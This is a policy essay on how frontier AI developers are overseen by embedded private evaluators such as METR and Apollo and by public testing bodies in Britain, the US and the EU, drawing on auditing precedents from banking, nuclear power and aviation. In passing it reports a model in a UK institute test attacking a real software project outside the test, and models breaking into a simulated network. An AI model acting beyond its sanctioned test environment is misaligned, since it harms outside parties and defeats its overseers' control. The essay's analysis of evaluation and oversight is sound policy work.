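Byrne is right to separate publication from confidential disclosure. Other developers would learn nothing from a report that only the committee had read, unless somebody leaked it. Leaks are a reasonable worry with a group of politicians and their staff, but the committee could reduce the risk by choosing one technical adviser to read the report in Anthropic's offices and advise the committee on whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence. If Anthropic rejected that too, its concern about other developers would look much less convincing.

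A confidential reader would also help METR answer its critics, who now have to take its judgement on trust because it can't show them its evidence.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

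All three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

The public facts don't settle who is right. A company must be able to enforce rules about sensitive information, and an employee could break those rules while talking to an evaluator about a real safety problem. But informal contact with staff is one of the best ways for an evaluator to learn what a company has left out of its official account.

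OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR five weeks after the dismissals, so the dispute didn't end that relationship. But it could make OpenAI's remaining staff more careful about what they tell METR, even if the company acted fairly. An engineer who doesn't know what they're allowed to share can stay safe by telling METR as little as possible.

OpenAI could publish clear rules on what its employees may tell an embedded evaluator without asking a manager first, and promise not to punish anyone who follows them. Employees would then know what they were allowed to say, and OpenAI could point to the rules if it dismissed someone for breaking them.

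### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum had tried to set common terms three weeks before the dismissals. Its open letter of 18 September, whose signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asks for five things:

- Evaluators should be independent of the developer, keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest.
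- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the developer's board without a filter.
- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators over reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or through their funding.
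- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders. They should also be able to talk candidly and privately with staff.

OpenAI's November terms for Apollo don't meet the last condition, since OpenAI chooses which models and records Apollo gets. The rule on staff conversations also fits badly with a right to candid discussion, because Apollo may not be able to use what it hears. Anthropic's October terms come closer.

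On redactions, the letter would allow a time-limited process to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, security and public safety. Anthropic could argue that research methods that might accelerate other developers are intellectual property, a danger to public safety, or both. So a developer could follow the Forum's conditions and still remove most of the evidence METR found most informative. The time limit would stop a developer from delaying a report indefinitely, but the letter doesn't require the redactions to expire.

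An expiry date on secrecy would also help. Details of how a company trains its models probably lose much of their commercial value within a couple of years, especially if the field is moving twice as fast as before. A developer could be allowed to keep a passage secret for 18 months, after which it would have to publish the passage or persuade an outside reviewer that it was still dangerous. Publication would come too late to inform a decision about the current model, but scientists could still check whether the evaluator had judged the evidence well.

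Access to the board is another way to get around redactions. METR could show directors the evidence it can't publish, and the directors have authority over the managers who redacted it. But directors also have a duty to the company, so they may agree with the managers that secrecy matters more than public trust.

The letter's protection against retaliation covers evaluators but not the employees who talk to them, and the OpenAI dismissals suggest this is a real gap. A developer that wants to discourage awkward conversations may find it easier to discipline its own staff than to expel a well-known evaluator.

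All five conditions are also voluntary, so Gyges's objection that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR applies even to a developer that adopts all of them. The Forum seems to recognise this, since its letter calls for such conditions to be standardised, codified and enforced.

### What a contract can hold a developer to

A contract can make some of these promises harder to withdraw. It could give METR a right to publish that continues after the relationship ends, so Anthropic couldn't block a nearly finished report by cancelling the work. It could also name an arbitrator with a security clearance to rule on disputed redactions within, say, 30 days.

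Guaranteed access would reduce the threat of expulsion. In the earlier hypothetical, an evaluator did better by being candid only if its reputation was worth more than 8 times a year's access. That threshold would fall to about 5 if the contract always had at least two more years to run, and to about 2.6 if it always had at least five. The contract would need to roll over automatically, because under an ordinary fixed term the guarantee shrinks every year and is gone by the time the developer decides whether to renew. Apollo's four-month pilot gives Apollo almost no such protection.

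Enforcement is harder. Only METR and Anthropic could normally enforce a contract between them, and METR would hesitate to sue a company it hoped to keep studying. If it did sue for damages, it could struggle to show what it had lost, because it took no fee for its assessment. The parties could also agree to weaken the contract later without the consent of the public, which has the most to lose and might never find out.

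A contract also can't help an evaluator that the developer refuses to work with. OpenAI could sign generous terms with Transluce and turn away every other applicant, and those applicants would have no agreement to enforce.

### Audits required by law

A law can require developers to have an outside audit, and Illinois is the first American state to do this for frontier AI. The annual audits under its SB 315 start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. By then, at the pace METR estimated, Anthropic will have made as much further progress as it used to make in about two years.

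The Illinois audit covers only compliance with the statute, so it is narrower than much of what METR does. An auditor could find that a company had followed its published safety procedures without assessing whether those procedures were good enough, or how fast AI was speeding up the company's research. The narrower question has the advantage of giving the auditor a definite claim to check, something Cotra finds lacking in most discussion of AI risk. But people could take a clean audit as reassurance about much more than it covered.

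A developer could meet this duty by using a different evaluator, as Anthropic could with its voluntary promises, so the law protects outside auditing in general better than it protects any particular critic.

How much the auditor can find out will depend heavily on its legal right of access to documents and staff. If the developer decides what is relevant, a mandatory audit could be shallower than METR's voluntary one. Financial auditing has long dealt with this problem, and its rules are a useful guide.

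### Rights that financial auditors have

Britain's Companies Act 2006 gives a company's auditor access to its books and accounts at all times. The auditor can also require employees to provide whatever information the auditor thinks necessary for the audit. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives a seriously misleading answer commits a crime.

OpenAI also offers its assessors access based on what each evaluation needs. The British rule differs mainly in letting the auditor decide what is needed. If OpenAI thinks a set of training records is irrelevant, Apollo has to persuade it otherwise, whereas a British auditor can insist on seeing them.

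A law for AI would have to name the equivalents of books and accounts. Test results, training logs, monitoring records and internal incident reports are reasonable candidates. The law should probably treat the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) differently, because anyone who stole a copy could run the model. Evaluators can do most of their work on the developer's machines without copying the weights.

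A company can weaken even a strong right of access by answering slowly or handing over more records than anyone can read. The investigators at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 had more records than they could read themselves, though nothing suggests OpenAI was trying to overwhelm them. A legal right helps most when the evaluator knows what to ask for, so it won't fully replace friendly engineers who point out where to look.

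Employees who speak to evaluators need protection as well. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. Outside evaluators aren't on that list. Adding evaluators with a formal role at the company would be a small change and would give staff much more confidence to speak to METR. The law could still let a company punish someone who gave an evaluator customer data or trade secrets unrelated to safety.

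SB 53 also has a sensible rule on redactions in the safety documents that developers publish themselves. A developer may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it has to describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. If a similar rule had covered METR's report, Anthropic would have had to give readers more than one general reason for the redactions. The FRONTIER Act would go further in one respect by letting the US government ask to see the evaluator's unredacted report, though that wouldn't help a committee of the British Parliament.

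### When the developer refuses

A right of access needs a consequence for developers who ignore it. Under one proposal, the evaluator would assume the worst and publish an adverse finding. This would put pressure on developers, but Shlegeris objects that such a rating is a poor estimate of the actual risk. A company might withhold records to hide a dangerous model, or because its lawyers are cautious.

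Accountants avoid this problem by separating two kinds of bad report. An auditor gives an adverse opinion when the evidence shows the accounts are seriously wrong. If the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to judge, it can issue a disclaimer, which means it offers no opinion. British law also requires auditors to say in their report if they didn't get all the information they needed. Apollo's promise to list the questions it couldn't assess is a voluntary step in this direction.

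A disclaimer is more honest than a guess, but a developer with something to hide may prefer one to the truth, because "We could not reach a conclusion" attracts little press attention. The law would have to penalize developers when missing records lead to a disclaimer. It could fine the developer for each month the records are missing, or bar it from describing the model as independently evaluated.

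Blocking the model's release would be a stronger penalty, but it could backfire in a small field. If SecureBio were the only organisation able to assess biological risks, its disclaimer would stop a product worth billions of dollars, so it might be reluctant to issue one over anything less than outright obstruction. An automatic fine would be easier to use, and the law could reserve a ban on release for developers that still refused after a regulator had investigated the dispute.

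The developer could also dismiss the evaluator. EU law lets a company dismiss its auditor mid-term only on proper grounds, which don't include a disagreement about accounting or audit methods. In Britain, an auditor who leaves a listed company has to give the reasons in writing, and these normally go to the shareholders.

AI evaluators need protection from dismissal more if the law also gives them good access. METR has some security now because a newcomer would struggle to get the same cooperation from Anthropic's staff. If every registered evaluator had a legal right to the same records, Anthropic could replace METR more easily, because Accenture or a new firm could start work the next day. That would help honest newcomers, but it would also help a developer replace a critical evaluator to get a gentler report. A right of access should therefore come with a limit on dismissal.

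## What can public testing bodies do that private evaluators cannot?

A government tester is harder to replace than a private one. Anthropic could end its arrangement with METR and bring in another evaluator, but it can't swap the British government for a more lenient one. Current British law does, however, allow Anthropic to refuse to let the government test a model.

The case for public testing has four main parts. Taxes pay for it, so no developer can threaten the tester's income. The tester doesn't need repeat business. The state can force a company to cooperate, and its officials can use secret information that private evaluators don't have. Of these, only tax funding is already in place in Britain, the United States and the EU.

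### Money, repeat business and secrets

A fee cap would not be a problem for any of the three public bodies. Each gets nearly all its income from one payer, but that payer isn't the company under test. A government might want a particular result, but that is a separate problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an essay from its first years, argues that outside evaluators owe much of their legitimacy to having no conflicts of interest, including when they choose which risks to test.

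A public body won't lose a fee if it annoys OpenAI, but it will want access to OpenAI's next model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute's whole way of working centers on access to the most advanced models before release. So the institute needs developers to keep coming back, much as a private evaluator needs repeat business, even though they don't pay it.

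The earlier model of candour gives a rough estimate of how much tax funding and a legal right of access would help. In that model, an evaluator benefited from candour only if its reputation was worth more than 8 times the yearly value of its relationship with the developer. If half of that value is the fee and half is access, tax funding removes the fee and lowers the threshold to 4. A legal right of access that also cut the chance of retaliation from 20% to 2% would lower it to 0.4. METR already avoids depending on fees by refusing developers' money, but it would need a law to gain a right of access.

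Secret information gives governments a clearer advantage. To judge whether a model makes an attack easier, evaluators need to know how the attack would really happen. According to the institute's essay, this often takes highly sensitive information about possible attackers and their methods. A private biologist can judge whether a model's instructions would work, but an intelligence agency may also know that a certain group has tried something similar and where it got stuck, which would show whether the model supplies what the group lacked.

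Private evaluators could get some of this information too, since governments routinely give security clearances to contractors' staff. But the government decides who gets a clearance and what they see. The European AI Office is less well placed than the other two, because the EU's member states run the main intelligence agencies and would have to share what they know with the Office.

Secrecy also makes the results harder to check. President Trump's order of June 2026 told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up classified tests of advanced models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026). The public would know even less about the evidence behind such a test, however good, than about the evidence Anthropic removed from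 METR's report.

### Who inspects aircraft, reactors and radios

Governments have had to choose between public and private inspectors in many other industries. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

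Stein and colleagues split each audit into three jobs: developing the tests and rules, collecting evidence, and judging it. They recorded who did each job and who supervised the auditors. They then rated each industry low, medium or high on seven features, using whatever figures they could find.

| Feature | What they used to measure it |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risk | Length of the technical standards, and the share still in draft |
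| Possible harm to outsiders | Britain's National Risk Register |
| Cost of checking a company's claims | How invasive the checks are |
| Sensitivity of the information | The strictest official secrecy rules that apply |
| Market concentration | The Herfindahl index |
| Rarity of the skills | Typical salaries |
| Public attention | Number of Google News results |

The top four rows make up "criticality." Public bodies did more of the auditing in industries with high criticality and a concentrated market. In aviation, they are heavily involved in all three jobs: collecting evidence, judging it, and checking the auditors. For radio devices, private auditors do the first two, and the government only checks the auditors.

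An inspector's independence is worth paying for when a mistake could kill people who never chose the risk. Speed and flexibility matter more for cheap devices that need checking by the thousands every year, and a government agency would struggle to keep up.

If only five companies develop frontier AI, a private evaluator has good reason to worry about losing one as a client, while a public body has a manageable number to test.

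Frontier AI is concentrated. The Herfindahl index measures concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares, in percentage points. Stein and colleagues assumed that two AI companies had 25% each and four had 12.5% each, which gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875, compared with 1,500 for nuclear power and 1,030 for aviation. Five companies of equal size would score 2,000.

Criticality is harder to estimate for AI. On a scale from 1 to 3, averaged over all the features, nuclear cybersecurity scored 2.66, power grids 1.86 and credit ratings 1.5. Stein and colleagues put advanced AI somewhere between 1.7 and 2.86, which covers most of that range. Anyone using their results therefore has to decide first how dangerous AI is, and people who disagree about that will probably disagree about who should test it.

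The study describes who audits but does not measure whether the audits work. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this, and they don't claim to have shown that high risk causes governments to take over auditing, which nine cases could hardly establish. A government might run an industry's inspections because of a famous accident decades ago, or because it already employed the experts. The study shows that public testing of dangerous products is normal, but it can't show that private testing would have been worse.

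If AI proves as critical as aviation or nuclear power, Stein and colleagues want public bodies, or private experts the government appoints, to test models for the most serious risks. These tests would involve sensitive information and require more access than an ordinary user gets, such as access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public supervision could audit companies' management and security and run standard benchmarks.

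In 2026, the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI all come from private organisations chosen by the developers. METR and Apollo Research are therefore doing some of the sensitive work that Stein and colleagues would give to the state.

### How many testers a government would need

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body closely involved in testing would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction like the United States. They divided the number of auditing staff at regulators in other industries by each industry's revenue, then scaled the ratios to an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. The aviation ratio gives 600 to 900 people, and the medical device ratio gives 100 to 200.

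The nuclear cybersecurity ratio gives 1,250 to 2,000 testers. The American regulator had only about 40 people on that work, but the market was tiny, so the ratio of staff to market size was high. Revenue is also a doubtful guide to workload. If AI revenue tripled, the aviation ratio would call for about 1,800 to 2,700 testers, but there might still be only five developers.

Their other method, which counts tasks, seems more useful. They list four intensive kinds of model test, such as attacks by experts and studies of how people use a model. Each could soon need 10 to 100 people for a month per model. If developers released a hypothetical 30 important models a year, the tests would require 100 to 1,000 full-time staff. AI agents could now do part of the work, although the investigators at OpenAI found their agents' analysis unreliable last summer.

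### The British, American and European bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute is at the bottom of that range. Its website lists £66 million in yearly funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of British supercomputers. Some of those staff research how to make AI safer, so fewer than 100 may be available for testing.

CAISI is now officially named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. IFP, an American think tank that wants the center to have more money, puts its operating budget at $15 million. At the British cost per technical employee, $10 million would pay for about a dozen people and $15 million for fewer than 20.

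The European Commission counted more than 125 people at its AI Office in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so far fewer could test a frontier model.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly money | £66 million | $10 million or $15 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Very few, with recent departures | Over 125 in 2025, many not technical |
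| Power to demand a model | None | None | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Publication | Publishes test results | Mostly stopped in 2026 | Must protect trade secrets |

Pay is a problem for any government hiring people who could work for a developer. In 2025 the UK institute advertised research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, and ordinary American federal pay scales stop a little below $200,000. METR promises salaries competitive with those at the top AI labs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri still credit the British institute with bringing top technical people into government, so some of them must have reasons other than pay for joining.

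The British institute would need about £200 million a year to employ 300 technical staff at its current cost per head. That is a lot for a research institute but not for a government that thinks AI could be as dangerous as nuclear power. Stein and colleagues suggest funding public testing partly through industry fees, which would need to be compulsory.

CAISI's older testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, are still running, but the government renegotiated them in line with President Trump's AI plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The public has learned little from these or from the three newer agreements. Reports in June said officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, which is why Budd wrote his letter. By August members of Congress were asking why CAISI's reports had stopped. The two evaluations CAISI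 is known to have published in 2026 cover Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The GLM-5.2 evaluation appears in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Z.ai released that model on 16 June, a week after the first reports of a halt, so the halt may have come later or had exceptions.

GLM-5.2 was also easy to access because Z.ai published its weights, so CAISI could test it without asking anyone. Private evaluators can do the same, and neither they nor public bodies have to stay on good terms with the developer to test models like this. The weights of the leading American models aren't public.

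CAISI's position is also legally weak. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no statute sets out its duties, and questions whether a bigger budget alone would give it enough authority. In June, a draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) proposed letting the Commerce Secretary study whether to move the center and what further authority it should have, which would not itself give CAISI a right to demand models.

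### Testing by permission

The British institute has no legal power to obtain models either. The parliamentary report *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) lists this among ten gaps in Britain's rules. It adds that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

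Companies can choose not to submit models to the institute, as Anthropic did with its latest model in September 2026. Two months earlier, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had told Parliament that the institute already got recent frontier models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

By 12 October the institute was testing the newest generation of models, according to Narayan. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that this followed work with developers and the US government. That suggests Britain may need some help from the US government, as well as the companies' consent, to get access to American models. A developer could also give one government access and refuse another, much as it can choose between private evaluators.

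A developer whose permission is needed for a test can limit the test's quality as well as block it. The institute's early essay estimated that automated tests take one or two weeks, including checks and a report, while the most rigorous work with human experts can take several more. A developer that hands over a model ten days before launch therefore leaves time for some automated testing but not for the most rigorous expert work.

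The institute's recent tests of OpenAI's models show what it can do when a developer cooperates. In December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. A typical attack by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

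The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave them extra access at the start. The institute disclosed all of this, which makes it easier to interpret the result and trust the institute.

A private evaluator such as Irregular could probably build a similar network and run the same attack, if OpenAI let it. The state's main advantage is in acting on the results. The British institute is already working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, so it can send its findings, including details too dangerous to publish, straight to the people who defend hospitals and power stations. METR can warn those people but can't direct their work.

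OpenAI had already given both models its "Critical" rating for hacking ability, and the institute agreed, so the December result doesn't show how OpenAI would react to a public tester that contradicted it. METR's reviews of Anthropic are weak evidence for the same reason.

Government testers also make mistakes. In July 2026, a model in one of the institute's tests attacked a real software project outside the test, and better legal powers wouldn't have prevented that.

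In October the British government proposed a clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). A month later the parliamentary committee still counted the lack of access powers as a gap. It also noted that most companies building the best models are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction.

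Britain could try to enforce a demand by restricting sales, but a developer might delay its launch there instead, because losing British customers for a few months would cost it much less than losing American ones. The institute would also have to become more like a regulator, which could change how openly engineers talk to it. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow.

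The EU has more to bargain with, because its market is much larger and its law is already in force. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, if the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer complies with the Act, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Commission has to give reasons and set a deadline. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the fine could reach $600 million.

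These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how developers respond. They are aimed at models on the European market, and it is unclear how early the AI Office could demand access to a model that a developer is still training or using only internally. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that some of the most important evidence is found in such models. The Commission has the strongest right of access of the three but probably too few staff to make full use of it. Britain has enough staff but no right to demand access.

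### Dividing the work between public and private testers

Governments can do some of the testing and leave the rest to private firms. The three jobs that Stein and colleagues describe can go to different organisations, and a shortage of experts makes some ways of dividing them more attractive than others.

The government could write the tests and have private firms run them. The UK institute already gives away Inspect, its software for building and running evaluations. A standard test leaves the firm that runs it less room to be lenient, and running a test takes less expertise than inventing one. Companies like Schellman, which already check cybersecurity, could then do work that now falls to a few specialists, which would increase the supply of testers without requiring another specialist organization like METR.

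A developer might train its model to pass a standard test. The government could publish practice questions and keep the real ones secret, but every firm that ran the test would see the real ones and might leak them. Standard tests are also no use for finding problems that nobody expected, such as the setting that weakened Anthropic's monitoring. They seem best for measuring known abilities, such as whether a model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack.

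A government could instead appoint private teams and lend them its legal powers. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and in 2025 the Commission invited bids worth about €9 million for technical help with the most serious AI risks. Stein and colleagues expect publicly appointed auditors to care about quality, because the government decides whether to hire them again. They also warn that public tendering is slow, and suggest keeping a pool of approved experts an agency can call on quickly.

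When the Commission appoints an evaluator, the developer no longer chooses who examines its model, but the pool of experts stays the same. Suppose the Commission appointed METR to examine an OpenAI model. OpenAI would have to give METR access for that job, but METR would still want OpenAI's voluntary cooperation for its other research, so it might use the Commission's powers less firmly than a public official would. The Commission could reduce this conflict by making the formal demands itself and giving METR no say in whether to impose a fine.

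The third possibility is for private evaluators to collect the evidence and public officials to judge it. This needs the fewest officials. METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Two officials could perhaps read the full evidence in three weeks, or six person-weeks. They could then say publicly whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions. This would make it riskier for any evaluator to soften a report.

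Officials who only read evidence can't easily tell what the evaluator failed to look for. They would need to repeat a sample of the tests themselves, which again requires skilled staff and access to the models. Agencies also learn to judge other people's tests by doing some testing themselves. Stein and colleagues found that in aviation, medical products and several other industries, public bodies learned from years of access to companies' information, then wrote clearer standards and gradually left more of the auditing to private firms. A government that gave all the testing of frontier models to private evaluators now would be delegating the work before its own staff knew what a good evaluation looked like.

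## How do public testing bodies lose their own independence?

A public testing body can lose its independence even with tax funding. If government staff can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one, they have to rely on people who can, most of whom work for developers or for evaluators that developers chose. This reliance can lead to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Pressure from the politicians above it can also compromise a public body's independence, as can a second duty to help the country's AI companies grow.

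### Two public examiners at the same bank

Some of the best evidence on how public inspectors differ comes from American banking. A state-chartered bank has both a state and a federal supervisor. Since the mid-1990s, the two have mostly taken turns examining the healthier banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. Each examination ends in a rating from 1 (few concerns) to 5 (extreme concerns).

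Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used these turns to compare how strict the two supervisors were. Comparing banks under different supervisors would be misleading, because a bank can switch to a supervisor it prefers. Countrywide, a big mortgage lender, switched in 2007 after its supervisors became more critical. Under the rotation, the turns follow a fixed calendar, so federal examiners are no more likely to arrive when a bank is in trouble.

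Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and state examiners 38%. When the federal examiner was from the Federal Reserve, the split was 73% to 27%. State examiners also made 55% of the upgrades, which undid some of the federal strictness. Agarwal and colleagues found the largest gap in the rating for management, probably the one that leaves examiners the most discretion. The sample excluded banks in serious trouble, but Amit Seru, one of the four economists, says in American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* that including them doesn't change the result.

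Two findings suggest that state examiners were too lenient, rather than federal examiners too harsh. A bank was 40% more likely to get into severe distress later if the gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger, and lending grew no more slowly under federal examiners. The economists acknowledge that these findings don't prove that leniency caused the distress.

Concern for the local economy was a major reason for state examiners' leniency, and high local unemployment had the largest effect. State agencies also lacked money and skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues partly blamed industry capture in a 2012 version of their paper, but their 2013 version found no support for corruption as a cause, including favours to future employers. Later research, such as *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026), still relies on the finding that state examiners are more lenient.

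A public inspector can be lenient with a company without receiving a fee from it or hoping for a job there. The closest AI equivalent of a state bank examiner may be a national institute whose government is counting on a few AI companies for economic growth.

### Inspectors who work on site

Inspectors do seem to benefit from being close to a company, as embedded AI evaluators are. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after a federal bank regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised took on more debt and ran a higher risk of failing than similar banks.

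But inspectors on site can miss serious problems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, leaking acid ate through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid over several years, leaving only a thin inner lining. Workers found the hole in March 2002 during repairs.

The NRC had already worried about cracks there and had drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001, but it let the plant run until mid-February. Its inspector general concluded that the NRC had done so largely to spare the owner money. The resident inspectors had missed the damage, but officials at headquarters made the decision to give the plant more time.

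Long contact can also make inspectors deferential. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it supervised banks. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who hesitated to challenge bankers, and some of the staff he interviewed called this "capture".

The NRC normally moves its resident inspectors after seven years at most. The UK AI Security Institute could likewise move its testers between developers without losing what they know.

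### Hiring from the industry

Staff movement between regulators and companies can improve enforcement as well as weaken it. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. In the main tests, lawyers who later joined private firms had enforced the law more aggressively, presumably because toughness showed their skill. Lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of the opposite.

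Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them.

The prospect of a job with a developer could make public AI testers either more rigorous or more lenient. A developer might want to hire the person who broke its safeguards, and publishing the tests would let testers build a reputation for finding problems. If the work stays secret, the developer may be the only possible employer that knows what a tester found and how hard the tester pushed, so secrecy could make staff movement more harmful. If public bodies were banned from hiring developers' staff, they would have very few people who understand frontier models.

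### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, authorises some Boeing employees to check Boeing's designs on its behalf. Boeing pays and manages these employees. When the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45.

Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't know. A panel of American and foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposed checks independently.

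A 2020 inquiry by the US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees with this authority, 39% of those who answered perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

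Delegation can work. The FAA had relied on it for decades while flying became very safe, and it could hardly have hired as many engineers as Boeing. But by late 2016 it had delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and it no longer knew enough to see that MCAS deserved separate attention.

A small public AI tester will have to accept many of the results in developers' system cards, but it should at least choose for itself which tests to repeat. It also needs enough access to notice when a developer changes a model or a safeguard after the tests.

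After the crashes, Congress required FAA approval for the people Boeing picks for this work and banned companies from interfering with them. An AI law that protected employees who speak to outside evaluators could also cover those who prepare evidence for a public tester.

### When a government dislikes the result

In August 2025, President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. He alleged, without evidence, that the figures were rigged.

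In 2007, Argentina's government began replacing staff at the national statistics office, and official inflation soon looked much too low. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, collected supermarkets' online prices and found inflation nearly three times the official rate. Economists could expose the false figures because supermarket prices are public, but hardly anyone outside a developer could check a government's false statement about an unreleased model.

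The name, mission and leadership of CAISI, the American testing body, have all changed, but there is no public evidence that anybody has altered any of its findings.

| Date | Change at the American body |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The Biden administration announces the US AI Safety Institute |
| June 2025 | The Trump administration renames it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns becomes director and loses the job within days |
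| June 2026 | Officials reportedly tell it to stop publishing reports on leading models |
| July 2026 | The next director, Chris Fall, resigns after three months |
| Autumn 2026 | It becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |

The report of the June instruction came from the Wall Street Journal, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. Stanciuc (2026) reported Fall's departure in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Nobody had given a reason for it, according to the Chinese news report *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数* (张). The head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since Fall left.

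Burns's dismissal is a difficult case for supporters of strict independence rules. According to 张, The Washington Post reported that officials forced Burns out over past work at Anthropic while the administration was in conflict with the company. An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule might also have kept Burns away from tests of Anthropic's models. But it would have applied equally to a former OpenAI employee, and would usually have let Burns run everything else.

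The government then made a major decision about Anthropic without giving CAISI a central role. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic had disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers after the government, citing national security, imposed export controls. The Commerce Department lifted the order at the end of the month, once Secretary Howard Lutnick was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans.

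So the US government will sometimes act against a leading American developer. Outsiders can't tell how much the decision was based on evidence about the models and how much on the government's quarrel with Anthropic. A published CAISI test would have helped them judge.

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November, officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could mute or alter the center's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more money and prominence. If both happen, the center might test more models but tell the public less about them.

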